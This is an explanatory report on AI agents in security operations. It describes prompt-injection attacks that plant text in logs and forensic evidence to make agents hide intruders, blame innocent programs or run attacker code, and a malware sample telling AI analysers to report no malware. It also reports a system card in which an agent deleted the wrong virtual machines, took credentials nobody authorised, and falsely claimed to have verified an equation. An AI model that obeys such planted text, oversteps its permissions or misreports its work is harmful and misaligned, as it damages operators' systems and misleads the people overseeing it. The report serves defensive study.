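Tenet found a related flaw that did have an ordinary fix. A malicious document could make Anthropic's Claude Desktop program send data out of its isolated environment. Anthropic repaired the flaw before the talk but did not issue a CVE, the public reference number that companies use to track a flaw.

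Tenet recommends watching what an agent is about to do and stopping it before it acts, which is close to what the company sells. It has also released a free tool for the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor that blocks outgoing network connections by default and asks a person to approve every command. Tenet says the network block alone would stop the attacker's download and the data leak. The block would probably not stop the Cloudflare attack, because an agent that manages Cloudflare settings needs to connect to Cloudflare. Human approval could stop that attack if the approver realised that the DNS records did not need repair.

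*'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), from the security research and advisory firm IANS, recommends a stricter separation, in which agents that read logs and alerts can't change anything and have no access to DNS, production systems or the systems that manage accounts. IANS expert Jessica Hebenstreit concluded that "we're not ready for a fully autonomous SOC". Read-only access would have prevented the harmful changes in all three demonstrations, but it would also have stopped the agents from making any repairs, which many buyers want them to do.

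### A forensic agent with administrator rights

Tenet attacked general coding agents that people had connected to monitoring services. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, Yusuke Nakajima of the incident response team at the Japanese technology company NTT DATA attacked an agent doing security work. He connected a language model to Velociraptor, a tool investigators use to collect evidence from many computers and run commands on them.

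Nakajima assumed that an intruder already controlled one Windows computer and that an analyst had asked the agent to examine it. This attacker has more access than Tenet's outsider had, but that is normal in an investigation. Whoever controls a computer can write much of the evidence on it. The planted text imitated the format of Velociraptor's results and was written as if it came from an administrator.

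He showed three kinds of result. The agent reported no threat, although the intruder's program was in the evidence. It called a legitimate Microsoft update task malicious and invented reasons. It also used Velociraptor's own capabilities to run the attacker's program on both the Windows computer and a connected Linux one.

Nakajima measured a success rate only for hiding the intruder. He tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, 50 times each.

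| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with fixed answer format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The analyst's wording affected the attack's success at least as much as the choice of model did. With Qwen3-235B, the model used in the live demonstrations, a change of wording raised the success rate from 0% to 100%, so a vendor could truthfully report either number.

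Nakajima credits the fixed format with reducing the rate to about zero on all four models, but gpt-oss-120B still hid the intruder in six of 50 trials. The detailed request also told the model to work in steps and listed signs of trouble to look for, so the format may not explain the whole reduction. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, false claims of authority still changed a third of labels when the model had to choose from a fixed list. None of Nakajima's four models is among today's strongest. He used open models because investigators handle sensitive data and sometimes work on networks with no outside connection.

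The agent in Nakajima's demonstrations had administrator rights, but Velociraptor also has an investigator role, which he considers sufficient for most forensic work. That role can't run arbitrary commands or use certain functions of the central server. With it, the planted text could no longer turn the tool against other computers, though the agent could still hide the intruder or blame an innocent program.

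None of these demonstrations shows how much planted text would survive a large company's log systems. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, studied this in a real company's pipeline. He listed the fields that an attacker can write to and that reach a working SIEM intact, then tested whether text in each field reached and influenced the agents. The study could separate realistic attacks from theoretical ones, but only its abstract is public, and it contains no results.

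### The same deception with different permissions

The table compares the effects of deceiving an agent that can only read with those of deceiving one that can also change systems. Entries marked "inferred" are likely consequences that nobody demonstrated in these cases.

| Deception | Agent that can only read | Agent that can also change systems |
|---|---|---|
| False source for an attack | Sends the analyst to the payroll computer (LevelBlue) | Isolates the payroll computer (inferred) |
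| False repair in a firewall log | Recommends the change to a person (inferred) | Redirects the company's website and email (Tenet) |
| False instruction in collected evidence | Reports no threat, or blames an innocent program (Nakajima) | Runs the attacker's program on two computers (Nakajima) |

An agent with read-only access can cause a harmful change only if a person acts on its advice. That person may reject the change because they know that the payroll computer was off that night, or that nobody asked for new DNS records. But they may also be tired and trust the agent, and then the same harm happens later. Read-only access gives less protection when the attacker wants the defenders to do nothing, because an agent can report that there is no threat even if it can't change anything.

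Two months after Tenet's talk, Cloudflare (2026) described a team of AI agents that analyse alerts in its managed security service. Conventional software gathers the evidence by fixed rules, and models interpret it and send recommendations to human analysts. A false report could still deceive the models, but they don't choose which evidence the software collects, and the analysts decide what to do about the recommendations.

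An attacker who can influence the agent would choose which mistake it makes. In the earlier calculation of when to act without approval, *C*, the cost of acting wrongly, therefore becomes the cost of the worst action that the agent's permissions allow.

Suppose a laptop agent can isolate only one laptop, which does 1 unit of damage, and 20% of attempts to deceive it succeed. A gateway agent uses a better model, so only 2% of attempts succeed, but it can cut off the remote-access gateway, which does 100 units of damage. The expected damage per attempt is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units for the laptop agent and 0.02 × 100 = 2 units for the gateway agent, which is ten times as much even though attackers deceive the gateway agent a tenth as often.

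If the laptop agent may isolate any of 500 laptops, in the worst case it could isolate all of them. A limit of five isolations an hour, enforced by separate software, would reduce the worst case for the first hour to five laptops without changing the model. The limit would also slow the agent during a real outbreak that had reached 50 laptops, so someone would need the power to lift it.

### Misuse under a valid identity

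An agent that isolates machines, changes firewall rules or disables accounts signs in with credentials the company issued. When an attacker deceives it, those credentials are still valid and the agent is still allowed to take the action. Tenet says this is why "nothing ever trips an alarm". SC Media also reports that security software on laptops and servers treats an agent's actions as authorised.

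The problem is worse for a defensive agent than for most others, because its normal work looks drastic. Monitoring software might well raise an alert if a payroll clerk's account disabled an administrator's account at three in the morning, but if the defensive agent did it, the log would resemble those from times when the agent had stopped a real intruder.

Tenet's claim is too strong for rare actions. Most companies seldom change the DNS records for their main website, so a person could check every change, whoever made it. That check would have caught the Cloudflare attack, perhaps within minutes. The same approach would not work for laptop isolation if the agent isolates laptops several times a night. To find the one isolation that an attacker caused, somebody would have to compare the agent's stated reason for each one with evidence the attacker could not have written.

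Finding out afterwards what happened can be harder still. Many agents work through the account of the person who started them, so the log records their actions as that person's. If it shows that an engineer changed the DNS records, the engineer may have done it, the agent may have made a mistake, an outsider may have deceived the agent, or someone may have stolen the engineer's password. Jeff Brown, another of IANS's experts, calls this "attribution collapse". He warns that a regulated company might then lack the evidence to judge how serious an incident was and be unable to establish who was responsible for the change.

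IANS recommends giving every agent its own account and logging its actions separately from people's. Investigators could then tell the agent's changes from the engineer's. To tell a mistake from a deception, they would also need a record of what the agent read before it acted, stored where the agent cannot alter it.

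## Incidents involving automated defence and repair

The best-documented failures of automated defence involve either older security software or AI agents that people were using for other work. One reason is that a company can't report that its agent changed a setting if it can't tell whether the agent or an engineer did it. The harm in the documented cases was usually real, and no researcher chose the set-up. But incidents can't show how often the software fails, because nobody counts the times it worked.

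### Security software without language models

For decades, antivirus programs have acted without asking for approval, usually deleting or quarantining a file as soon as they recognise it as malicious. Their makers regularly send out new descriptions of what to look for. On 21 April 2010, an update from the antivirus company McAfee caused its software to misidentify svchost.exe, a program Windows uses to run many background services, as a virus. On computers running Windows XP with its third service pack, the software removed or blocked the program, and many of these computers lost their network connections or kept restarting. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Many copies of one AI agent could similarly make the same mistake at once.

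The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was much larger, and it began with a crash rather than a mistaken judgement. CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, has a sensor on each protected computer, and the sensor receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including certification by Microsoft. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that specify which suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. These files contain settings rather than program code, and CrowdStrike uses them to respond to new threats "at operational speed" (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024).

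In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added the ability to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this feature listed 21 items for the sensor to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first few updates all used a wildcard for the 21st item. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing item.

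At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update that did require a particular value for the 21st item. A checking program had passed the update because the program was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have accessed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error like this crashes the whole computer. That part also loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

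The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of Windows computers were affected, and Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

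CrowdStrike had sent the update through its fast route without releasing it in stages. If it had gone first to 1% of those 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could probably have stopped the release before the rest received it. A delay of a few hours would have done customers little harm. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, so it was not urgently needed to stop an attack in progress.

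CrowdStrike later changed the sensor to check that a value exists before reading it. The company now tests each new set of criteria instead of relying on a test of the first. It releases updates to a small group of machines first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period at each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive the updates. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code.

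Staged release would work just as well for an agent that installs the same fix on a thousand servers. It is less useful when the agent writes a new command for each machine, because one command's success is then weak evidence that the next will work. The months of trouble-free updates before the crash were no evidence that the 21st item was safe, because none of those updates had used it. Likewise, an agent that has safely isolated a thousand laptops may never have isolated one that other equipment depends on, such as the laptop that runs a warehouse's label printers.

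Attackers have also misused older defences. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes a ransomware group that took over the account of an employee in a victim's information security team and used it to open the company's EDR software. An existing rule suppressed alerts about certain users' activity in one folder. The group widened the rule to cover all users so that it could keep malicious programs in the folder without setting off alerts. The account had permission to change the rule, so the group did not need to exploit a flaw in the EDR software. A defensive agent with the same permission would give attackers another account to steal, and they might also be able to deceive the agent.

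### AI agents doing other work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published with the model in July 2026, describes three cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions while working as an agent inside the company.

In one incident, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. The agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later reported that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

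In another case, a user had asked the agent to keep a job running, but the job could not read its files in the cloud. The agent searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to a different machine and restarted the job. Nobody had authorised this. In the third case, which involved no damage to a system, the agent wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

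OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat actions as allowed unless clearly forbidden. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol did such things more often than the previous model, though still rarely, and it advises people to supervise the agent during long tasks. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so its comparison between the two models may not hold for them.

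The virtual machine case matters for defensive work because human approval did not prevent the error. A person approved the deletion of three named machines, and the agent deleted three others. Similarly, if an analyst approves "isolate the infected laptop" and the agent cannfind that laptop's name in the inventory, it could isolate one with a similar name. Separate software could prevent this by comparing each command's target with the one the analyst approved and refusing the command if they differ.

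The credentials case shows a weakness in least privilege. The agent lacked the access it needed until it found credentials on a machine. Defensive agents work on machines where people and programs have left passwords, so restricting an agent's own account may not restrict what it can access. OpenAI also found that the overreach could be worse when the instructions stressed persistence. A SOC facing a three-day deadline gives this kind of instruction if it tells its agent to keep going until every flaw is fixed.

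The credentials case is less relevant to an agent with fewer tools. A coding agent usually has a general command line, which lets it do almost anything its user can. If a company instead gives a defensive agent only a short list of functions, such as isolating one named machine, the agent cannot search folders for passwords.

In July 2025, an attacker compromised the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The compromise involved no misjudgement by a model. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build system had broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public source repository, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Amazon distributed the release to users, but the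 malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and issued a clean version.

The bulletin does not describe what the code would have done, but Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the code contained commands intended to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon's own checks had let the code through. By Amazon's account, the attacker's error in the code prevented any change to customers' systems.

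An attacker could reach a defensive agent by the same route, and would not need to plant text in a log and hope that the agent acted on it. The damage could be greater, because an agent in a SOC may have permission to act on every machine in the company. Tests of how well models resist planted text would not reveal this weakness, which is common in all kinds of software. The usual remedies apply, such as narrow permissions for the build system and human review of each change before release. Customers can also delay updates to the agent for a day or two, although they would then wait longer for genuine fixes.

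### The attack on more than 90 organisations

In a blog post introducing its threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that attackers exploited "legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" in 2025 to steal credentials and cryptocurrency. Some headlines have called these security tools, but the report does not describe them that way. The widely repeated figure therefore does not show that attackers have already turned AI security tools against their owners on a large scale.

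In August 2025, an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, to a public code library. When programmers installed these versions, the attacker's code searched their computers for command-line AI assistants, such as Claude and Gemini, and used them to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

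The figure comes from one campaign against programmers, and the tools were general AI assistants. It counts customers who ran the code, but the report does not give the number whose assistant obeyed or the number who lost anything. The case is still relevant to defence because an intruder who gets into a machine can use an AI agent already there. A defensive agent would be more valuable to the intruder than a coding assistant because of its privileges.

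### Attempts to mislead AI security tools

Real attackers have tried to deceive AI systems that do defensive work. In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in the program with instructions for any AI model that might analyse it to forget what it had been told earlier and report that it had found no malware. The passage failed against both models that Check Point tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

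Check Point thought the program might be an experiment or an unfinished part of something larger, because it set up resources that it never used and displayed the data it collected without sending it anywhere. Its text was also a blunt command, which seldom worked in the 2026 experiments either, so its failure is little reason to think that a better-written text would fail. Check Point expects more attempts and more skilful ones, just as attackers learned to detect isolated test environments after defenders began running suspicious files in them.

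CrowdStrike reports a second attempt, in which attackers hid text in a deceptive email to confuse an AI system that triages mail. It says such techniques have not yet proved consistently effective on a large scale. Neither this case nor Check Point's has a known victim.

Known attempts are probably a biased sample, because defenders are more likely to find planted text that fails. If the text works, the agent closes the alert and nobody has a reason to open the file. Investigators might find the text later, after the intruder has done visible damage, but only if they examine what the agent read as well as what the intruder did. The two cases are good evidence that attackers have thought of the method, but not of how often it succeeds.

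### Why mistakes by defensive agents seldom become public

None of these cases involved an AI agent in a SOC isolating the wrong machine, closing a real alert or damaging a system during a repair. Agents made comparable mistakes in experiments, so they probably make them in real SOCs too. Few such mistakes would be reported publicly even if they were common.

Companies have little duty to report incidents involving automated defence and repair. Laws on reporting security incidents mostly concern stolen personal data and serious disruption to important services. An agent that wrongly cuts a laptop off from the network for a morning causes neither. Even when a company must report a breach, it may not have to mention which tool dismissed the first alert.

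When an agent's mistake contributes to a serious incident, the incident is often blamed on something else. If an agent closes an alert about a stolen password and the intruder later encrypts the company's files, the public account will probably name the password as the cause. If an agent's repair takes down a website, the company may accurately attribute the outage to a configuration error without mentioning the agent.

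Many agents also cannot do visible harm by themselves. Cloudflare's agents leave decisions to analysts, for example, and CrowdStrike describes the agent-based techniques in its threat research as support for human analysts. A bad recommendation does damage only if an analyst accepts it, and it then becomes the analyst's mistake.

The better-known failures became public for reasons that would seldom apply to an agent in a security operations centre (SOC). Millions of people could see the effects of CrowdStrike's update. Amazon had to tell its users to remove a faulty version. OpenAI monitors how its staff use its agents and publishes some of what it finds, which few companies do for their security tools.

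Incident databases don't fill the gap, because they can depend on the press and so miss mistakes that no journalist has heard of. After GPT-5.6's release, several users complained that it had deleted their files or data. One of them, Matt Shumer, acknowledged giving the agent full access to his computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The OECD's AI incident monitor also recorded the complaints. Its entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and cites a news article to justify its classification.

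The number of public cases reveals almost nothing about how often agents make mistakes unless one also knows how many agents are in use and what share of their mistakes becomes public. Suppose 500 organisations each let an agent isolate laptops on its own, and each agent isolates two laptops by mistake every week. That makes 52,000 mistakes a year. If one in 50,000 became public, outsiders would hear of about one a year. They would also hear of about one a year if agents made a tenth as many mistakes and ten times the share became public.

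The lack of known disasters is slightly more informative. If an agent had disconnected all of a large airline's computers, many people would have noticed, and investigators would probably have identified the agent as the cause. But the absence of such disasters among agents with narrow permissions is not evidence that agents with broad permissions would be safe.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

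In October 2026, defenders came under the kind of pressure that might lead them to hand repairs to an agent. PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, had flaws that could let an outsider take over a server without signing in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but that the bugs remained because nobody could exploit them at the time.

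In early August, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a working way to exploit the flaws known as PHP2Shell (Pearlman, 2026). A small group then worked in secret for about ten weeks on a fix, which changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

Information about the flaws leaked just before the release. On Tuesday 20 October, their reference numbers appeared on internet forums with a severity score of 10, the highest possible. The actual score was 9.2, which is still critical. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own working attack. On Wednesday morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, released packages containing the fix before PHP's developers had announced it. Anyone who compared these packages with the old versions could start to work out what the flaws were.

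PHP's developers released the fixed versions at 14:00 UTC that day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days earlier, on 17 October. Even an agent that installed every update within a minute would have had no fix to install during those four days. Mass exploitation attempts began soon after the release, when many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

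Website owners had hours to decide whether to trust a fix that the developers had had weeks to prepare. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reactions, includes a suggested workaround, which was to change certain settings until the fix arrived. The person who suggested it said it was unofficial and would only lower the risk. When somebody asked whether one such change might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that the only mitigation was to update. An agent told to protect a server immediately could have found the workaround online, applied it and reported the job as done.

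Many owners took their sites offline instead. Irei (2026) recalls in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists the Internet Archive among the affected sites. Japanese banks also went offline.

Whether that was sensible depends on the site. Suppose that testing the fix takes six hours, each hour offline costs 1 unit, and a successful attack would cost 1,000. If the chance of such an attack during those six hours is 1%, staying online while testing costs 10 units on average, and going offline costs 6. Installing the fix immediately, without testing, would cost only 2.5 units on average if it had a 5% chance of breaking the site and a broken site cost 50. At a bank, however, a faulty update might corrupt payment records. If that raised the cost of a failure to 500 units, installing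 immediately would cost 25 on average, and going offline would be the best option. An agent that could install updates but had no authority to take the site offline could not choose it.

The attacks did less damage than people had feared. By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's federal cyber security agency. Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and had broken into a network connected to the US government. At the end of the month, Whittaker concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

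By December, Irei was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims is not enough to tell, because it could reflect either quick updates and website closures or flaws that were hard to exploit. The BSI's finding supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first. Nobody had that finding on the Tuesday evening when the news leaked, and an owner who saw a severity score of 10 and a video of a working attack had good reason to assume the worst.

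AI's known role in the response was modest. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that AI helped defenders test fixes, and describes the shutdowns as deliberate decisions by website operators. This is not evidence that agents installed fixes or took sites offline on their own, so the emergency does not show how a defensive agent would have coped.

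## Surveys and workplace studies of how defenders use and check agents

Survey companies have asked security staff whether their organisations let agents act alone, because public incidents are little guide to how many do. Most respondents say a person must approve what the AI does. How much harm approval prevents depends on how approvers behave when the agent is wrong and time is short, and few studies have measured that.

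### How much autonomy defenders report

The most detailed figures come from *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells security software that can act by itself. Darktrace and the research firm AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries online in October and November 2025. Respondents chose the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" from a short list.

| Respondents | AI can act independently, including some remediation | AI can act with human approval | AI only recommends | No role, or not sure |
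|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 70% | 13% | 3% |
| Chief information security officers | 18% | 75% | 5% | 2% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% | 3% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% | 6% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% | 6% |

Executives reported full autonomy twice as often as analysts did. Darktrace suspects that leaders overestimate how advanced their organisations are. But the survey did not pair executives with analysts from the same organisation, so the two groups may work in different kinds of company. The overall figure reflects leaders' answers more than analysts', because only 8% of respondents were operators, analysts or incident responders.

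The 14% also covers more kinds of use than it appears to. A SOC whose software blocks one kind of address automatically but requires approval for everything else could choose either of the first two answers. "AI" also includes older machine-learning products as well as language-model agents.

*Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey that the threat intelligence company Flashpoint published in October. In the survey, 25% of security teams were actively using AI agents for defence, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering agents for the next one or two years, and 20% had no plans. Palmer does not give the sample size or the wording of the question.

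Almost a year earlier, 67% of Darktrace's respondents said their security software included agentic AI. Adoption is unlikely to have fallen by more than half since then, so the difference probably comes from who answered and how they understood the question. Darktrace listed agentic AI as one of seven types of AI and acknowledges that some people may have confused them. A company whose supplier had added an agent that nobody used could truthfully answer yes to Darktrace and no to Flashpoint. Some respondents also count pilots as deployment. In a survey by the consulting firm EY, 95% of security leaders said they were already deploying AI in security operations, but 67% of respondents were still in "pilot mode".

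SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* describes a survey of 1,350 security and IT decision-makers, which Sapio Research carried out for the security company Arctic Wolf. Of those surveyed, 14% called AI central to their security strategy. Although 72% thought AI was better than people at identifying threats, only 53% trusted it with a narrow action such as blocking a malicious address at the firewall.

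Surveys of AI use in general report much more autonomy. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit everything their agents do. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. Neither figure is evidence that SOCs have stopped requiring human approval, because an organisation may let an agent answer customers' questions on its own but not isolate a server.

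### Evidence of haste

None of these surveys measures haste with defensive agents well. A good one would ask teams that already use such an agent whether the launch date was set before testing began, how long the agent was limited to giving advice, and which tests the team dropped. The nearest evidence concerns AI in general. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers a study by Syskit, which sells Microsoft 365 management software. The study found that only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review. Some of the others may have skipped the review because they were in a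 hurry, but they may also never have planned one.

Some of the pressure seems to come from senior executives, who were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). Half of Flashpoint's respondents expected their budget to rise in the next year, and none expected a cut. A larger budget could pay for testing as easily as for a rushed purchase. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) describes AI as the main reason for new security spending while overall budgets barely grow. Neither Flashpoint's report nor SecurityInfoWatch's links the money to a deadline.

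*SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that security teams' own rules for AI are also at an early stage, citing the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. However, 74% of Darktrace's respondents said they were limiting what AI could do in their SOC until it could explain its output better. The surveys therefore suggest that most security teams are fairly careful, though they provide little information about the minority that lets AI act alone.

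### Analysts using language models at work

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent that gathered evidence on an alert and drafted the report for closing it. The agent had read-only access to data. In the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it, and six used it on 108 alerts.

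The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 98 alerts (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). Often they knew something that the agent could not look up. Of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those came from a single rule about a networking service that students commonly use. One analyst asked where a suspicious web domain came from and found that the agent had invented it.

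So the analysts were evidently reading the drafts. But the published counts imply that they changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less serious. They kept all 38 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts and never added an action that it had not recommended. Those 38 verdicts may all have been right, but nobody rechecked them independently, so an analyst could have accepted a wrong one and missed an attack.

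The analysts hardly used the agent until the researchers made it attach a screenshot of each source it had consulted. They used it on 1.4% of alerts in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four. A separate program took the screenshots, so an analyst could confirm a finding without repeating the search. The three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per alert, including interruptions. All three thought the agent saved them time, but nobody had timed them working without it.

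By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts used an unofficial tool at their own risk, which may have made them careful. They might have checked less if their managers had formally approved it.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated over-reliance the highest of five risks of language models. They blamed time pressure, fatigue and habit, among other things, and a few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that when people find a model works well, they skip the review once "because it's easier", and then keep skipping it.

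Many participants also described competitive pressure to adopt the technology, which one engineer called "immense". The interviews help explain how over-reliance might develop, but they do not measure how common it is. The interviewers had named over-reliance as a risk before asking participants to rate it.

### A trial of wrong advice with security analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how analysts respond to an agent's mistakes. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside the company each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 52 worked without AI and 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations. The other 59 received the emails in an order set by the agent, starting with those it judged suspicious, but did not know that AI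 was involved.

The agent had judged all the selected emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each queue contained one malicious email whose verdict was changed to safe and one harmless email whose verdict was changed to malicious.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' error | Without AI | With the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "safe" | Missed the malicious email | 17% | 46% |
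| Wrongly "malicious" | Called the harmless email malicious | 48% | 54% |

The first difference, 29 percentage points, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second could easily be due to chance, but with groups this small, the true effect could still be as large as about 25 points. The agent also helped when it was right. Analysts who saw its verdicts cleared 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% for analysts without AI.

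Seeing the agent's verdict may not explain the whole 29-point difference. Analysts with the agent reached the wrongly cleared email among the last 20, after the suspicious ones, while the group without AI worked in random order. Bono had also told the analysts with the agent that 95% of its "safe" verdicts were correct, which gave them good reason to trust those verdicts.

In a SOC, the result on "safe" verdicts applies to an agent's proposals to close alerts, while "malicious" verdicts are more like requests to isolate a machine. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict were not clearly more likely to accept a false alarm, but they still accepted about half of them. An approver who did no better would let through about half of an agent's mistaken isolations.

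The analysts spent about two minutes on each email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) Their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, as an analyst's standing at work might. But Bono did not vary the time allowed, so the trial does not show how much worse people perform when they have to hurry. Thurner and colleagues propose a timed experiment with junior and senior analysts, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there is little research on how the presentation of AI advice affects analysts' decisions.

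### Evidence from other professions

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) directly tested how time pressure affects pathology experts' use of AI advice. The experts first judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and right advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements. The 7% rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the errors appeared to be larger when the experts had to hurry.

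That 7% is not comparable with Bono's 46%, because the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right. The experts had also decided on an answer before they saw the AI's. According to the research review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), deciding first reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.

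The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An approval screen can create the same problem if agreeing takes one click and refusing requires a written reason. The participants were not defending a network, so the experiment is better evidence of what might go wrong in a SOC than of how often it does.

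### Three hundred approvals in a shift

An analyst who had to approve 300 actions in an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds for each, with no breaks. If 150 of the requests arrived within two hours, she would have 48 seconds for each of those. At the two minutes per email that Bono's analysts took, 300 requests would take ten hours. At 7.6 minutes each, the fastest median in the university SOC, they would take 38 hours.

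In 96 seconds, she can check that the request is for the right machine, find out whether it is a laptop or a server, and perhaps open one log record. That is too little time to repeat the investigation, which would mean searching other machines and phoning the employee.

Her check is weaker still if the agent also wrote the summary. She can see whether the recommendation follows from the summary, but it usually will, because the agent based both on the same understanding of events. If the agent has mistaken a nightly backup for data theft, the summary will describe a theft and isolating the server will look sensible.

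Omissions are particularly hard to spot, whether planted text causes them, as in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, or the model makes them on its own. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together could save effort and read better.

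Screenshots help, but the agent still chooses which sources to consult, and a genuine screenshot can show a false explanation planted by an intruder. A reviewer with only 96 seconds would often do better to check one fact in a record that neither the agent nor the intruder can alter.

An intruder can also reduce the time available for each request by generating harmless but suspicious activity. If that activity produced another 300 requests, the average would fall to 48 seconds. The 70% in Darktrace's survey who require approval could include SOCs that handle five requests a shift and SOCs that handle 500, and approval probably protects those with five much better.

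### Fewer approvals for costlier actions

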